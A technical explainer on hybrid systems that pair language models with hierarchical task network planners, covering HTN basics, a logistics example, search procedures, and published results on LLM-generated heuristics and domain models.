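# Combining Language Models with Hierarchical Task Network Planners

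## How an HTN planner works and why language models are added to it

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that looks for a sequence of actions leading from a known starting point to a desired result. Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, one of its older forms, dates to the 1970s. A person who knows the work writes rules for breaking large tasks into smaller ones, and a program applies them until a person or machine can carry out every remaining step directly. In *SHOP2*, Nau, Au and colleagues (2011) compare these rules to standard operating procedures and list uses including production-line scheduling, spacecraft, evacuation planning and the game of bridge.

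Researchers now combine these planners with language models, the large neural networks trained on text that power chatbots such as ChatGPT. Writing an HTN planner's rules takes expert labour, but a language model can draft them quickly. Its output may be wrong, but a planner can check parts of it mechanically. How much the planner can check depends on what it takes as input and what it does with that input.

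### The parts of a planning problem

*ChatHTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2025) describes a planner that consults ChatGPT when none of its own rules applies. The paper explains the planner with an example from logistics, a standard test domain in which trucks carry packages within a city and planes carry them between airports. A package going from a post office in city A to one in city B travels by truck, then by plane, then by truck again.

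A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. The relevant facts at the start are at(pkg, officeA), at(truckA, officeA), at(plane, airportA) and at(truckB, airportB), along with some that never change, such as which places share a city and which are airports. The planner treats any fact not in the set as false.

An operator, or action, is a basic step with preconditions that must hold before it and effects that change the state. The example needs four:

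- load(v, p, l) requires vehicle v and package p at place l. Afterwards p is in v and no longer at l.
- drive(t, l, m) requires truck t at l, and l and m in the same city. Afterwards t is at m and no longer at l.
- fly(a, l, m) does the same for plane a, and requires l and m to be airports.
- unload(v, p, l) requires v at l and p in v. Afterwards p is at l and no longer in v.

Höller, Behnke and colleagues (2019), in *HDDL*, write the result of applying action a in state s as γ(s, a) = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a). This removes the facts that a deletes from s, then puts in the facts that a adds. For example, loading the package at the first post office deletes at(pkg, officeA) and adds in(pkg, truckA).

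Tasks come in two sorts. A primitive task is one that a single action carries out, such as load(truckA, pkg, officeA). A compound task, such as transportPackage(pkg, officeA, officeB), names work that the planner must split into subtasks before anyone can do it. A method is a rule for one such split, together with the conditions under which the planner may use it, and all the methods for a domain make up its method library. Four methods are enough here:

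| Method | Compound task | Conditions | Subtasks, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| by-air | transportPackage(p, s, d) | s and d in different cities; x an airport in the city of s; y an airport in the city of d | truckTransport(p, s, x), planeTransport(p, x, y), truckTransport(p, y, d) |
| in-town | transportPackage(p, s, d) | s and d in the same city | truckTransport(p, s, d) |
| truck-ready | truckTransport(p, s, d) | p at s; a truck t at s; s and d in the same city | load(t, p, s), drive(t, s, d), unload(t, p, d) |
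| plane-ready | planeTransport(p, s, d) | p at s; a plane a at s; s and d airports | load(a, p, s), fly(a, s, d), unload(a, p, d) |

The operators, compound tasks and methods form the domain model, the planner's description of its world. A problem instance adds the objects, initial state and initial tasks of one case. A classical planner, which has no methods, takes a goal formula such as at(pkg, officeB) and looks for any sequence of actions that makes it true. In *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle*, Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha (2026) give the textbook form of the HTN problem as P = (Σ, s₀, T), where Σ holds the actions and methods, s₀ is the initial state and T is a sequence of tasks. Solving P means applying methods to the tasks in T until they yield a plan, a sequence of actions ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩.

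### From one task to nine actions

The planner's list starts with one task, transportPackage(pkg, officeA, officeB). Only the by-air method applies, because the offices are in different cities. The planner sets x to airportA and y to airportB, then replaces the task with three others: truckTransport(pkg, officeA, airportA), planeTransport(pkg, airportA, airportB) and truckTransport(pkg, airportB, officeB).

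The planner takes up the first truck journey. The method truck-ready requires the package and a truck to be at officeA, and truckA is there, so load, drive and unload go to the front of the list. All three are primitive, so the planner checks the preconditions of each in turn, applies its effects to the state and adds it to the plan. It then looks at planeTransport, whose method requires the package to be at airportA, a condition that became true only with the third action. The same thing happens at the second airport.

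| Leg | Actions added to the plan | Positions afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Truck, city A | load(truckA, pkg, officeA); drive(truckA, officeA, airportA); unload(truckA, pkg, airportA) | pkg, truckA and plane at airportA; truckB at airportB |
| Plane | load(plane, pkg, airportA); fly(plane, airportA, airportB); unload(plane, pkg, airportB) | pkg, plane and truckB at airportB; truckA at airportA |
| Truck, city B | load(truckB, pkg, airportB); drive(truckB, airportB, officeB); unload(truckB, pkg, officeB) | pkg and truckB at officeB; plane at airportB; truckA at airportA |

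The list is now empty and the plan has nine actions.

### The search procedure

SHOP, the Simple Hierarchical Ordered Planner that Dana Nau and colleagues introduced in 1999, does this with a depth-first search, which follows one choice as far as it leads before trying another. In outline:

```
seek(state, tasks, plan):
    if tasks is empty: return plan
    t = first task;  rest = the other tasks
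    if t is primitive:
        if the preconditions of t hold in state:
            return seek(apply(t, state), rest, plan + [t])
        return FAIL
    for each method m, with each choice of values
            for its variables, that applies to t in state:
        result = seek(state, subtasks(m) + rest, plan)
        if result is not FAIL: return result
    return FAIL
```

Backtracking happens in the loop. Suppose city A had a second airport with no plane, and the planner tried it first as the value of x. It would plan the truck journey there, reach planeTransport, find no method that applies and return FAIL. Control would go back to the choice of x, and the planner would remove the three truck actions from the plan and try airportA. Nothing has moved in the real world yet, so the wrong choice wastes only computing time.

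SHOP plans tasks in the order they will be executed, so the exact state is available whenever it tests a condition. A method's conditions can therefore include arithmetic or calls to outside programs, for instance to check whether a plane has enough fuel. Nau (2025) notes in *HTN Representation and Planning* that most HTN planning implementations search depth-first.

### One method in HDDL

Planners long had their own input languages. Höller and colleagues proposed HDDL, the Hierarchical Domain Definition Language, as a common one. It extends PDDL, the standard language for classical planning problems, with compound tasks and methods. The truck method from the table looks like this:

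```
(:method truck-ready
  :parameters (?p - package ?t - truck ?s ?d - location)
  :task (truckTransport ?p ?s ?d)
  :precondition (and (at ?p ?s) (at ?t ?s) (same-city ?s ?d))
  :ordered-subtasks (and
    (load ?t ?p ?s)
    (drive ?t ?s ?d)
    (unload ?t ?p ?d)))
```

Names that begin with a question mark are variables, and each has a type. The :task line gives the compound task that the method splits. The problem file lists the objects, the initial facts and, in a section marked :htn, the initial tasks. A goal formula is optional.

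Two differences between HDDL and SHOP matter to anyone who generates planning files automatically. HDDL requires the author to declare every compound task, whereas SHOP treats any task name without an operator as compound. If the author of a SHOP file forgets to define an action, the file still looks valid, and the mistake appears only later as a task that no method can decompose. SHOP also lets one method contain if–else branches, each of which applies only when the conditions of all earlier branches fail. HDDL has no such construct, so a translator has to write each branch as a separate method and add the negated conditions of the earlier branches.

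Pyhop, a planner of fewer than 150 lines on which Muñoz-Avila and colleagues built their system, accepts actions and methods written as ordinary Python functions rather than in a dedicated language. Authors don't have to learn a new language, but Nau points out that the planner cannot identify a method's subtasks in advance, which makes the search harder to guide.

### Total and partial order

The methods above are totally ordered, meaning each one fixes the full sequence of its subtasks. A partially ordered method fixes only some of the order and lets the planner interleave the rest with other work. HDDL expresses this with :subtasks and a separate :ordering section that lists pairs such as t1 < t2.

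Suppose two packages at officeA must both go to officeB, and the methods first bring a vehicle to the package and express every journey as a compound task get-to(v, l), which needs no action when v is already at l. If the planner must finish one package before it starts the next, the plan takes 21 actions: nine for the first package and twelve for the second, because both trucks and the plane have to come back. If the planner may interleave the two, the plan takes only 15: six loads, six unloads and three journeys. In *Total-Order Planning with Partially Ordered Subtasks*, Nau, Muñoz-Avila and colleagues (2001) report that interleaving let them write a much simpler knowledge base for SHOP2, the successor to SHOP, which then found plans of similar quality more efficiently.

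Interleaving can cause errors when a method applies because a truck is free, but another task takes the truck before the method's first action runs. HDDL allows this because the condition of a partially ordered method need only have held at some point before its subtasks begin. SHOP2 is stricter. Once it chooses a method, it works on that method's subtasks first until it has planned the first action, so the condition still holds when that action starts. A method's author can protect the truck for longer by making the first action a reservation, which deletes the fact that the truck is available.

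Partial order also has a theoretical drawback. According to Nau, totally ordered HTN planning is decidable, meaning that some procedure can always determine whether a plan exists, but no procedure can do this for every partially ordered problem. This is a worst-case result, and most practical libraries are far simpler.

### What soundness and completeness cover

A planner is sound if every plan it returns is correct according to its domain model, and complete if it returns a plan whenever the domain model allows one. A planner can have both properties even if its domain model does not match the world. For the 2000 planning competition, the SHOP team wrote its domain descriptions by hand and made mistakes in two of them. The search procedure worked as designed, but some of the resulting plans were wrong, and the judges disqualified SHOP from both domains. For SHOP2, the team wrote a translator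 that turned the official PDDL operators into a correct starting point, then added the methods by hand.

"Correct" also has a narrow meaning in HTN planning. In the standard definition, a compound task is only a name, with no effects of its own, and a solution is any executable plan that the methods can produce from the initial tasks. If the library had a separate method for the last truck journey and its author forgot the unload, the planner would return eight actions that end with the package inside truckB at the right address, and that plan would count as a solution. Adding the goal formula at(pkg, officeB) to the problem file would expose the mistake. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues instead give each compound task its own preconditions and effects (an annotated task), which the planner then tests with an extra step called a verifier task.

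Completeness is harder to guarantee. Nau and colleagues describe SHOP2 as sound and complete over a large class of problems, while Muñoz-Avila and colleagues state that planners such as SHOP are not complete. Both statements can be true because the SHOP2 procedure picks a method "nondeterministically", which in effect assumes that a right choice will be tried. A real program has to try the choices in some order, and a depth-first program may never backtrack from a bad one.

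The transport domain in the HDDL paper contains a method that can send a planner into an endless loop. It splits get-to(d) into get-to(x), where x is an intermediate stop, followed by drive(x, d). A truck might be at place 0, with roads from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2, and the task get-to(2). The planner correctly picks 1 as the stop. For get-to(1) it then picks 2 as the stop, which produces get-to(2) again in the same state, because the plan contains no actions yet. This can repeat forever, although a plan of two drives exists. One remedy is to limit the depth of the search and raise the limit step by step, but this takes extra time because the planner repeats work. ChatHTN records each state-task pair it meets and abandons a branch when a pair recurs. Its developers needed this because some of the splits that ChatGPT supplied led to endless loops.

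### Why add a language model

Good methods improve a planner's performance. In the 2002 planning competition, SHOP2 solved 899 of 904 problems, more than any other entrant, and the three planners that used hand-written domain knowledge generally ran much faster than most of those that used only the operators. SHOP2's developers also reported putting a great deal of effort into writing its methods. The effort varies by domain. When *From Classical to Hierarchical* (2021) converted classical benchmark domains into hierarchical ones, methods were easy to write for some domains, but for others even identifying relevant methods was difficult. Nau and colleagues, however, found one transport domain fairly straightforward to express with methods, and then needed several months to restate it in PDDL for competitors that used no methods.

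Writing methods takes labour, and an HTN planner also needs a usable method for every compound task in every situation that may arise. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues call this one of HTN planning's most stringent requirements and an instance of the old "knowledge engineering bottleneck". The four-method library above fails after small changes. If truckA starts at the airport, truck-ready no longer applies, and the planner reports failure although driving the truck back would solve the problem. If plane-ready is removed, the planner stops after the first leg, even though load, fly and unload are all still in its domain model. Both results are correct, since a complete planner has to find a plan only where its methods admit one. An author can add a method for fetching a truck but will not foresee every such case, so a language model's broad knowledge of how people do things looks useful here.

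Asking a language model for the whole plan avoids the need for the library but gives up the guarantee. The way a language model generates text does not ensure that each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes, or that the model will report failure when no plan exists. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues observe that a language model can produce a plan for a problem that lacks a key resource, such as a delivery between cities with no plane. On such a problem, SHOP would try its options and return FAIL.

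For some years, another reason for building hybrids was that language models planned badly. Studies from 2022 to 2024 found them unreliable even on small problems, and as late as January 2025, *A Roadmap to Guide the Integration of LLMs in Hierarchical Planning* (Puerta-Merino, Núñez-Molina and colleagues, 2025) reported about 4% correct plans from a language model working alone on HTN competition problems. Those findings are now out of date. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 classical planning tasks, against 234 for the best conventional planner. It is therefore an open question again whether a strong language model needs a planner, though it still can't guarantee that its plans are correct. Corrêa and colleagues checked every plan with VAL, a program that tests plans against a formal description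 of the actions, and rejected those that failed.

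## Choosing which part of the work the language model does

A planner's guarantee holds only relative to its inputs, so the damage a language model can do depends on whether it wrote those inputs, influenced the search or carried out the resulting plan. Existing systems use language models for all three of these tasks, in five main arrangements.

### Five arrangements

A parcel company could have a language model read a description of the work and write the domain model beforehand, including the operators, compound tasks and methods that the planner would use for every delivery. *Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs* (Puerta-Merino, Núñez-Molina and colleagues, 2025) presents L2HP, a software library that supports this. The company could also write the domain model itself and have the language model translate each customer's request into tasks and facts.

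A language model can also work inside the search. It can fill gaps in the method library during planning, as in ChatHTN, or guide the search by writing a small program that estimates which options the planner should try first. Finally, it can carry out the steps that a hierarchy prescribes, as in ProcLLM (*Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows*, Hsiao, Roberts and Smith, 2025).

| Language model's job | What goes in | What comes out | What an error causes | Who or what can catch it |
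|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the domain model beforehand | A description of the work | Operators, compound tasks and methods | No plan, if the file is broken or lacks an effect; a wrong plan, if a method omits a step | The parser and planner catch broken files; an expert, or a goal formula from another source, catches omitted steps |
| Translate the request | A request in ordinary language; the planner's task and object names | Initial tasks and facts, sometimes a goal formula | A correct plan for the wrong job; no plan, if a fact is missing | The person who made the request, if they see the translation; the parser, for unknown names |
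| Fill gaps during planning | A task with no usable method, the current state, the available actions | A sequence of primitive tasks | Wasted time; no plan; a plan with unwanted side effects | The planner, for preconditions and stated effects; an expert, for side effects |
| Write search guidance | The domain model and sample problems | A function that scores search positions | Wasted time; no plan within the time limit; a longer plan | Trial runs on sample problems |
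| Carry out prescribed steps | One subtask and the information it needs | An action, such as a tool call or a change to a file | A wrong action, perhaps one that nobody can undo | A check after each step by a program, a person or, as in ProcLLM, another language-model call |

Errors in the inputs are easy to miss, as with the forgotten unload in the previous section. Puerta-Merino and colleagues give a similar case from a block-stacking domain, where a generated method leaves out the subtask that unstacks a block and the planner raises no error. ChatHTN's verifier tasks can reject a bad suggestion, but if a language model also wrote the task effects, the same misunderstanding could appear in both the suggestion and the effects used to check it.

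The 2025 roadmap by Puerta-Merino and colleagues instead classifies hybrids by planning stage (problem definition, plan elaboration or post-processing) and by how the language model is improved. Writing the domain model and translating a request belong to problem definition, while gap filling and search guidance belong to plan elaboration. Carrying out steps doesn't clearly fit any one stage, because a system such as ProcLLM alternates between splitting tasks and acting on them. Post-processing can also include jobs that are not in the table, such as explaining a finished plan to its user.

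The roadmap's stages help to classify a system but are little help in judging its risks. For example, gap filling and search guidance share a stage, but a language model's suggestion can enter the plan only in gap filling. How to improve the language model is a separate choice, since a builder can add worked examples, feedback or repeated attempts to any of the five arrangements.

### How a language model can guide the search

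SHOP tries methods and variable values in the order it finds them. Other planners use a heuristic, a function that estimates how much work remains from a search position (a state plus the tasks still to plan). The planner then expands the most promising position, that is, generates the positions that can follow it.

Most heuristics are domain-independent, so one algorithm computes them for any domain file. One of these, TDG (for task decomposition graph), assigns each pending task the cost of its cheapest method and adds up the results, without using the current state. Suppose a package at officeA must go to airportA, and the planner can use truckA, which is at the office, or truckC, which is at the airport. With either truck, the pending tasks are get-to(t, officeA), load, get-to(t, airportA) and unload. The cheapest method for get-to applies when the truck has already arrived, and it needs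 no actions. TDG counts one for each method and one for each action, so it scores both options as 4, although truckA needs three actions and truckC needs four. A heuristic written for this domain could use the trucks' locations to rank truckA first.

Experts used to write such domain-specific heuristics by hand. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025), language models wrote them for classical planning. The resulting Python functions solved more competition tasks than h^FF, a standard domain-independent heuristic, even when h^FF ran in a much faster C++ planner.

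Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues (2026) extended the method to totally ordered HTN planning in *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*. They first released the paper in May 2026, and the figures below come from the revision of 23 November. In an earlier version, the method solved 131 of 139 problems in six domains, against 134 for the best conventional planner. That version's prompts included hints for each domain, which the revision leaves out of its main results.

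The revised study used nine language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each prompt contained the full HDDL domain file, the domain's smallest and largest problems, a working heuristic from another domain, and the class definitions of Pytrich, the Python planner that would run the result. It also listed coding patterns that had worked or failed before. The language model then had to follow a set procedure:

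1. Name the domain's main bottleneck.
2. Find two or three lower bounds on the remaining cost.
3. Do the slow preparation once, before the search starts.
4. Return the largest of the bounds for each position.
5. Add small penalties to break ties between interchangeable options.

The language models produced 928 candidate heuristics. Pytrich could load 563 of them, and 482 solved at least one problem.

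The test set had 180 problems from seven domains: mixing cocktails (Barman), stacking blocks (Blocksworld), moving crates with trucks and hoists (Depots), carrying packages between rooms (Robot), planetary exploration (Rover), the Towers of Hanoi (Towers) and a puzzle about switching lamps (Lamps). Each run had one processor core, 8 GB of memory and 30 minutes. In Pytrich, the researchers compared the generated heuristics with TDG and with LMCo, which counts landmarks, the facts or tasks that every solution must include. They also ran PANDA, a separate, well-established HTN planner. Its strongest setting here, RC^FF, turns each search position into a simplified classical planning problem and estimates how far that problem is from being solved.

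| Domain | Problems | TDG | LMCo | Generated, choice fixed in advance | Generated, best of all | PANDA RC^FF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barman | 20 | 18 | 19 | 18 | 20 | 18 |
| Blocksworld | 30 | 20 | 30 | 28 | 29 | 29 |
| Depots | 30 | 23 | 27 | 26 | 30 | 27 |
| Robot | 20 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 20 |
| Rover | 30 | 30 | 16 | 30 | 30 | 26 |
| Towers | 20 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Lamps | 30 | 15 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 19 |
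| Total solved | 180 | 132 | 130 | 143 | 155 | 153 |

The "best of all" column counts a problem as solved if any candidate from the five main language models solved it with any of three search algorithms. Meneguzzi and colleagues call this an upper bound that no deployed system can reach. For the "fixed in advance" column, they chose one language model and one search algorithm per domain using only the smallest problem. That is closer to real use, but it still takes the best of the chosen model's candidates on each problem, so matching it in practice would require running several candidates side by side. The other columns also benefit somewhat from hindsight, since they take the best of the three search algorithms.

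The evidence that generated heuristics beat the older ones in the same planner is fairly good, with 143 problems solved against 132 and 130. There is no clear winner between the generated heuristics and PANDA. The prompts included twelve of the test problems, and without those the best-of-all figure falls to 144 of 168, one behind PANDA's 145. The two systems also fail on different problems. Every heuristic in Pytrich stops at the same eleven Robot problems, which suggests a limit of the planner, while PANDA cannot finish its preparation for the three largest Rover problems in time.

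The number of expanded positions measures guidance more directly. With the best generated heuristic, the search expanded fewer positions than with TDG on 107 of the 132 problems that both solved, and the median ratio of positions expanded was 0.74. Compared with LMCo, it expanded fewer on 126 of 129, with a median ratio of 0.46. Most of this advantage disappears when the choice is fixed in advance, and the median ratio to TDG is then 1.00. The extra problems this configuration solves are mostly large.

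The generated heuristics helped most where TDG makes the mistake in the truck example. In Barman, many tasks have a method for when the work is already done, and search with the best generated heuristics expanded about 2% as many positions as search with TDG. In Towers, at most one method applies in any state, so no heuristic can help.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each solved 148 problems across their candidate heuristics, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 82. In five of the six domains where the researchers ran GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, neither model produced a heuristic that would load. Most of these failures came from a small interface mismatch, in which the generated class required an argument that the planner, Pytrich, does not supply at that point. The researchers did not change the prompt and retry, because they had already seen the test results. The failures are therefore weak evidence of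 how well the two models understand planning.

Meneguzzi and colleagues also varied the prompt, using Gemini 3 Flash. Adding the worked example reduced the share of candidates that crashed when run from 17.5% to 7.5% but did not improve the search. Adding domain hints reduced the number of expanded positions on 77% of shared problems under one of the search algorithms, but did not increase the number of problems solved overall. The example takes less work to add than the hints, since the same one works for nearly every domain.

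### Why a bad heuristic cannot make an invalid plan pass

Search with a heuristic looks like this in outline:

```
waiting = [(initial state, initial tasks, empty plan)]
while waiting is not empty:
    remove the position with the lowest score from waiting
    if it has no tasks left and any goal formula holds:
        return its plan
    t = its first task
    if t is primitive:
        if the preconditions of t hold:
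            add the position that follows t to waiting
    else:
        for each method that applies to t:
            add the position with t split into subtasks to waiting
return FAIL
```

Only the third line uses the heuristic. In greedy search, the score is the heuristic's estimate, and in A* search, it is the cost so far plus that estimate. The planner adds a position to the waiting list only after applying a method from the library or an action whose preconditions hold. Any plan it returns is therefore valid according to the domain model, even if the estimates are random.

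This argument assumes that the generated code only returns a number. In Pytrich, the heuristic is a Python program that receives the planner's description of the problem, and Python does not stop it from changing that description. A careful builder would run the code in isolation and check the final plan with a separate verifier.

Forty-four of the candidate heuristics for Depots expanded the same number of positions as one another on every problem, and all solved the same 17 of the 30. Most looked up information under a name that Pytrich does not use, found nothing, and so returned the same estimate for every position. The trial run on the smallest problem couldn't reveal this, because an unguided search solves that problem too. A better trial would include a problem that unguided search fails on.

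An informative heuristic can also be slow. On Blocksworld, the time per position for one Claude Opus 4.6 heuristic rose from 37 to 261 microseconds as the problems grew, while LMCo's stayed near 20. A planner that runs out of time or memory returns no plan, even if one exists.

Some planners discard any position with an infinite heuristic estimate, assuming that no plan can follow from it. If the estimate is wrong, they can discard the only solution. Pytrich avoids this by never discarding a position because of its score.

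Plan quality can suffer as well. In classical planning, A* finds a lowest-cost plan if its heuristic is admissible, meaning that it never overestimates the remaining cost. If the heuristic overestimates along the best route, A* may return a worse plan. The prompts asked for lower bounds, but the generated code may not comply. The strongest Depots heuristic, which solved all 30 problems, opens with a comment that clearing a blocking crate takes at least two actions, but the code counts four, so its estimate may exceed the true cost.

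*LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write a proof along with the heuristic. The proof must show that the heuristic h satisfies h(s) = 0 in every goal state s, and h(s) ≤ c(a) + h(s′) whenever action a, with cost c(a), leads from s to s′. Applying the inequality to each action of a plan in turn gives h(s₀) ≤ c(a₁) + … + c(aₙ), so the estimate at the start can't exceed the cost of any plan. Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, verifies the proof for the same code that the planner runs.

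GPT-5.6 Sol, which could run the planner and correct its own mistakes, produced accepted proofs for all thirteen domains the researchers tried. With the resulting heuristics, LeanPlan solved 348 of 1,170 test tasks, while Scorpion, a leading optimal planner, solved 272. LeanPlan handles only classical planning, so an HTN version would need new proofs about tasks and methods.

### A procedure for choosing

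The questions below run from whether a hybrid is worthwhile to how much of its behaviour someone must approve in advance.

1. **Is a hybrid necessary?** If a company has a tested method library and its planner solves the daily cases in time, adding a language model brings little benefit. Good methods already guide the search, and HyperTensioN won the HTN track of the 2020 planning competition without any heuristic. If the actions exist in PDDL but nobody has written methods, a classical planner may be enough, or a strong language model whose plans go through a validator. The language models that Corrêa and colleagues tested did worse when the researchers replaced all meaningful names with meaningless ones, so a builder who takes this route should keep the names descriptive. For a single low-stakes job whose steps are easy to undo, a language model can simply choose each step as it goes.

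2. **What would a wrong action cost?** Where it could injure someone, the language model should not have the final word on what counts as correct. Search guidance suits such cases. In *Personalized Medication Planning via Direct Domain Modeling and LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2026), GPT-5.1 writes only the heuristic for each patient's problem, and the safety limits and permitted doses come from a separate problem description. The quality of the result still depends on whether those limits are right.

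3. **Who can write or review the methods?** An expert with time to write them can leave the language model to translate requests or guide the search. An expert with less time can review a generated draft. Leung, Shen and Ye (2026), in *Procedural Memory for Language Agents*, advise treating a task structure that a language model extracted from documents as a hypothesis, and they consider expert review the strongest available guarantee in high-stakes domains. If nobody can review the methods, a builder should use generated ones only where mistakes are cheap. Gap filling is an option if someone can at least state what each task must achieve.

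4. **How many similar cases will there be?** Writing and checking a domain model, or testing twenty candidate heuristics, pays off over hundreds of deliveries but not over one. Once the domain model or heuristic is ready, the planner needs no further language-model calls to use it. Gap filling may need new calls whenever the library falls short, and translation needs at least one for each request. Step execution is usually the most expensive per case, because the language model works on every subtask.

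5. **Must someone approve the plan before it runs?** If so, planning has to finish before execution starts. Jacopin, Jacopin and Takahashi (2026), in *HTN Planning as a Coordination Layer for Multi-Server MCP Tool Orchestration*, have an HTN planner fix the full sequence of calls to outside software tools, which an expert can inspect and authorise. Their system ran an eight-step search for drug targets three times, with the same steps in the same order. It needs two language-model calls for a workflow of any length, where an agent that chooses each step needs nine for eight steps. That saving follows from the design, and the researchers did not time a competing agent. Gap filling also yields a complete plan to inspect, but a second run may produce a different one, so the reviewer should approve the stored plan and not the system that made it. When a language model decides how to carry out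 each step, a reviewer can approve the hierarchy in advance but not the actions.

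## Writing a method library with a language model

Writing the domain model before planning starts takes five steps: choosing a source, defining the facts and operators, naming the compound tasks and what each must achieve, drafting the methods, and running the result through a parser and a planner. A builder can also ask the language model for everything at once, as Puerta-Merino and colleagues did when they tested L2HP.

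### One prompt for the whole domain model

L2HP extends L2P, a software library for writing PDDL files with language models. In the test, it put the description of a planning problem into a fixed template and sent it to Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of Google's faster and cheaper language models. The template specified an answer in Markdown, a simple text format with headings and lists. Puerta-Merino and colleagues chose Markdown because language models write it more reliably than HDDL and because it lets them reason before giving a final definition. A parser then extracted the types, predicates (templates for facts, such as at(x, y)), actions, tasks and methods. L2HP wrote these into planning files, and the Aries planner tried to solve the problem.

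The researchers used 2,270 problems from five domains of PlanBench, a collection of planning problems in ordinary English. Each problem describes the available actions and their restrictions, the initial situation and the goal. They ran the set twice, once asking for PDDL and once for HDDL. They counted the answers the parser could read, the files Aries could load, and the files for which Aries found a plan.

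| Domain | Problems | Read, PDDL | Read, HDDL | Loaded, PDDL | Loaded, HDDL | Plan found, PDDL | Plan found, HDDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 600 | 99 | 0 | 92 | 0 | 88 | 0 |
| Mystery | 600 | 169 | 423 | 121 | 16 | 98 | 10 |
| Depots | 500 | 237 | 343 | 78 | 6 | 64 | 4 |
| Logistics | 285 | 173 | 29 | 102 | 1 | 85 | 0 |
| OD_Logistics | 285 | 79 | 108 | 68 | 7 | 66 | 3 |
| Total | 2,270 | 757 | 903 | 461 | 30 | 401 | 17 |
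| Share of all problems | | 33.3% | 39.8% | 20.3% | 1.3% | 17.7% | 0.75% |

Gemini followed the template about equally often in PDDL and HDDL, but Aries then loaded 61% of the readable PDDL answers and only 3% of the readable HDDL ones. A file can fail to load because two definitions conflict, for example when the language model names both a type and an object "block".

Some of the failures probably have little to do with planning. Mystery is Blocksworld with its names disguised, yet the parser could read 423 HDDL answers for Mystery and none for Blocksworld. A language model that could not work out how to stack blocks would hardly do better with the names disguised. More likely, it phrased its Blocksworld answers in ways the parser could not read. In one of the paper's examples, the language model wrote "a table called ?t" where the parser required a variable and its type.

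The test's results are a limited guide to what a builder could expect today. Gemini 2.0 Flash is several generations old, and it had one attempt at each problem and received no error messages, although L2P already has a repair function for PDDL. PlanBench's texts list every action but no compound tasks, and they give the goal as a set of facts, so the model had to invent the compound tasks, the methods and the initial task list. Puerta-Merino and colleagues point out that this often leads to shallow hierarchies that gain little from HTN planning.

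The test also required a new domain model for each of the 2,270 problems, although there were only five domains. A parcel company needs one good library, which it can redraft and correct before using it thousands of times.

The 17 HDDL files that produced a plan may still be wrong. Comparing their plans with PlanBench's reference plans would not show which files are correct, because a correct domain model can lead to a different plan and a faulty one can lead to the same plan by coincidence.

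### Choosing the source

The source determines how much the language model has to invent.

| Source | What it supplies | What the language model must work out |
|---|---|---|
| A description written for the purpose | Actions and restrictions, if the author lists them | Tasks, methods and often the initial tasks |
| Manuals and written procedures | Steps in order, often under headings that can serve as task names | The exact effects of each step, and conditions the writer thought too obvious to mention |
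| Tool specifications | The name and inputs of each tool | What each call changes, what it returns and when to make it |
| Videos and other demonstrations | A sequence of steps that worked once | Which details mattered, and other ways to do the task |
| Earlier domain models | A complete set of files that a planner has already run | What to change for the new job |

Fine-Morris and colleagues proposed in 2025 that a language model should draft hierarchical domain models from documents about the task. La, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning HTNs from Visual Demonstration with Vision-Language Models* that the proposal showed that prompts built on documents can produce plausible HDDL structure. This does not establish that the drafts work. For example, a depot manual might list loading, flying and unloading in the right order but omit that the plane has to be at the airport first,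 because human readers already know this.

Tool specifications describe inputs more precisely but may not describe results. Jacopin and colleagues, whose planner coordinates outside software tools, define one action for each tool that a workflow uses. Their drug-target example connects to eight servers for biological databases, with 140 tools in all. None of the servers specifies the format of its replies, so the researchers wrote rules by hand to extract the values that later steps need, such as the identifier of a disease.

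La and colleagues tested Vision2HTN, a system that gives a language model video frames of a demonstration and an existing PDDL domain, and asks it to write tasks and methods in HDDL. They used GPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro on two domains, Blocksworld and Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and have to prepare and deliver soup. The PANDA planner then had 60 seconds to find a plan for each test problem.

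In Blocksworld, libraries drafted without video did better on average than those drafted with it. La and colleagues suspect that Blocksworld was already in the language models' training data and that the video was only a distraction. Video was more useful in Overcooked when the problem required cooperation. On the hardest problems, some libraries drafted from videos of cooks working together solved a few, while those drafted without video or from a video of cooks working separately solved none. Demonstrations should therefore include difficult cases as well as routine ones.

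Reusing domain models is another way to limit how much the language model invents. *Enhancing HTN planning with large language models and case-based retrieval*, a 2025 University of Stuttgart thesis, describes a system that extracts the main elements of a request, then either retrieves a stored domain model or generates a new one. It writes the files in HPDL, another extension of PDDL with tasks and methods. The SH planner runs the files after validation, and the system can store the result for reuse. On 425 tasks from more than 130 domains, the system produced a plan over 87% of the time.

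That figure is far above L2HP's 0.75%, but the tests used different tasks and different language-model pipelines, so the difference does not measure the benefit of stored cases alone. The figure also counts every plan found, whether or not it is correct. Reuse makes errors more serious, because a stored method with a missing step can cause the same mistake in every later job that retrieves it.

### Fixing the predicates and operators

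The next step is to settle the vocabulary, which for the parcel company consists of the types (package, truck, plane, location), the predicates (at, in, airport, same-city) and the four operators. Every later prompt should include this list and tell the language model to use the names exactly. Otherwise one method may test at(p, s) while an operator sets located(p, s), and the planner will treat these as unrelated facts. To avoid this, Vision2HTN's prompt requests new predicates only when the draft needs them.

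Errors in operators have different symptoms. In one L2HP example, the action that stacks one block on another does not record that the first is now on top of the second, so no sequence of actions can reach the goal and the planner finds no plan. A missing deletion is harder to spot. Suppose load puts the package in the truck but does not delete at(pkg, officeA). After a delivery, the planner's state has the package at both its destination and officeA. If a second truck is at officeA, the planner could deliver the same package to another address and report no error.

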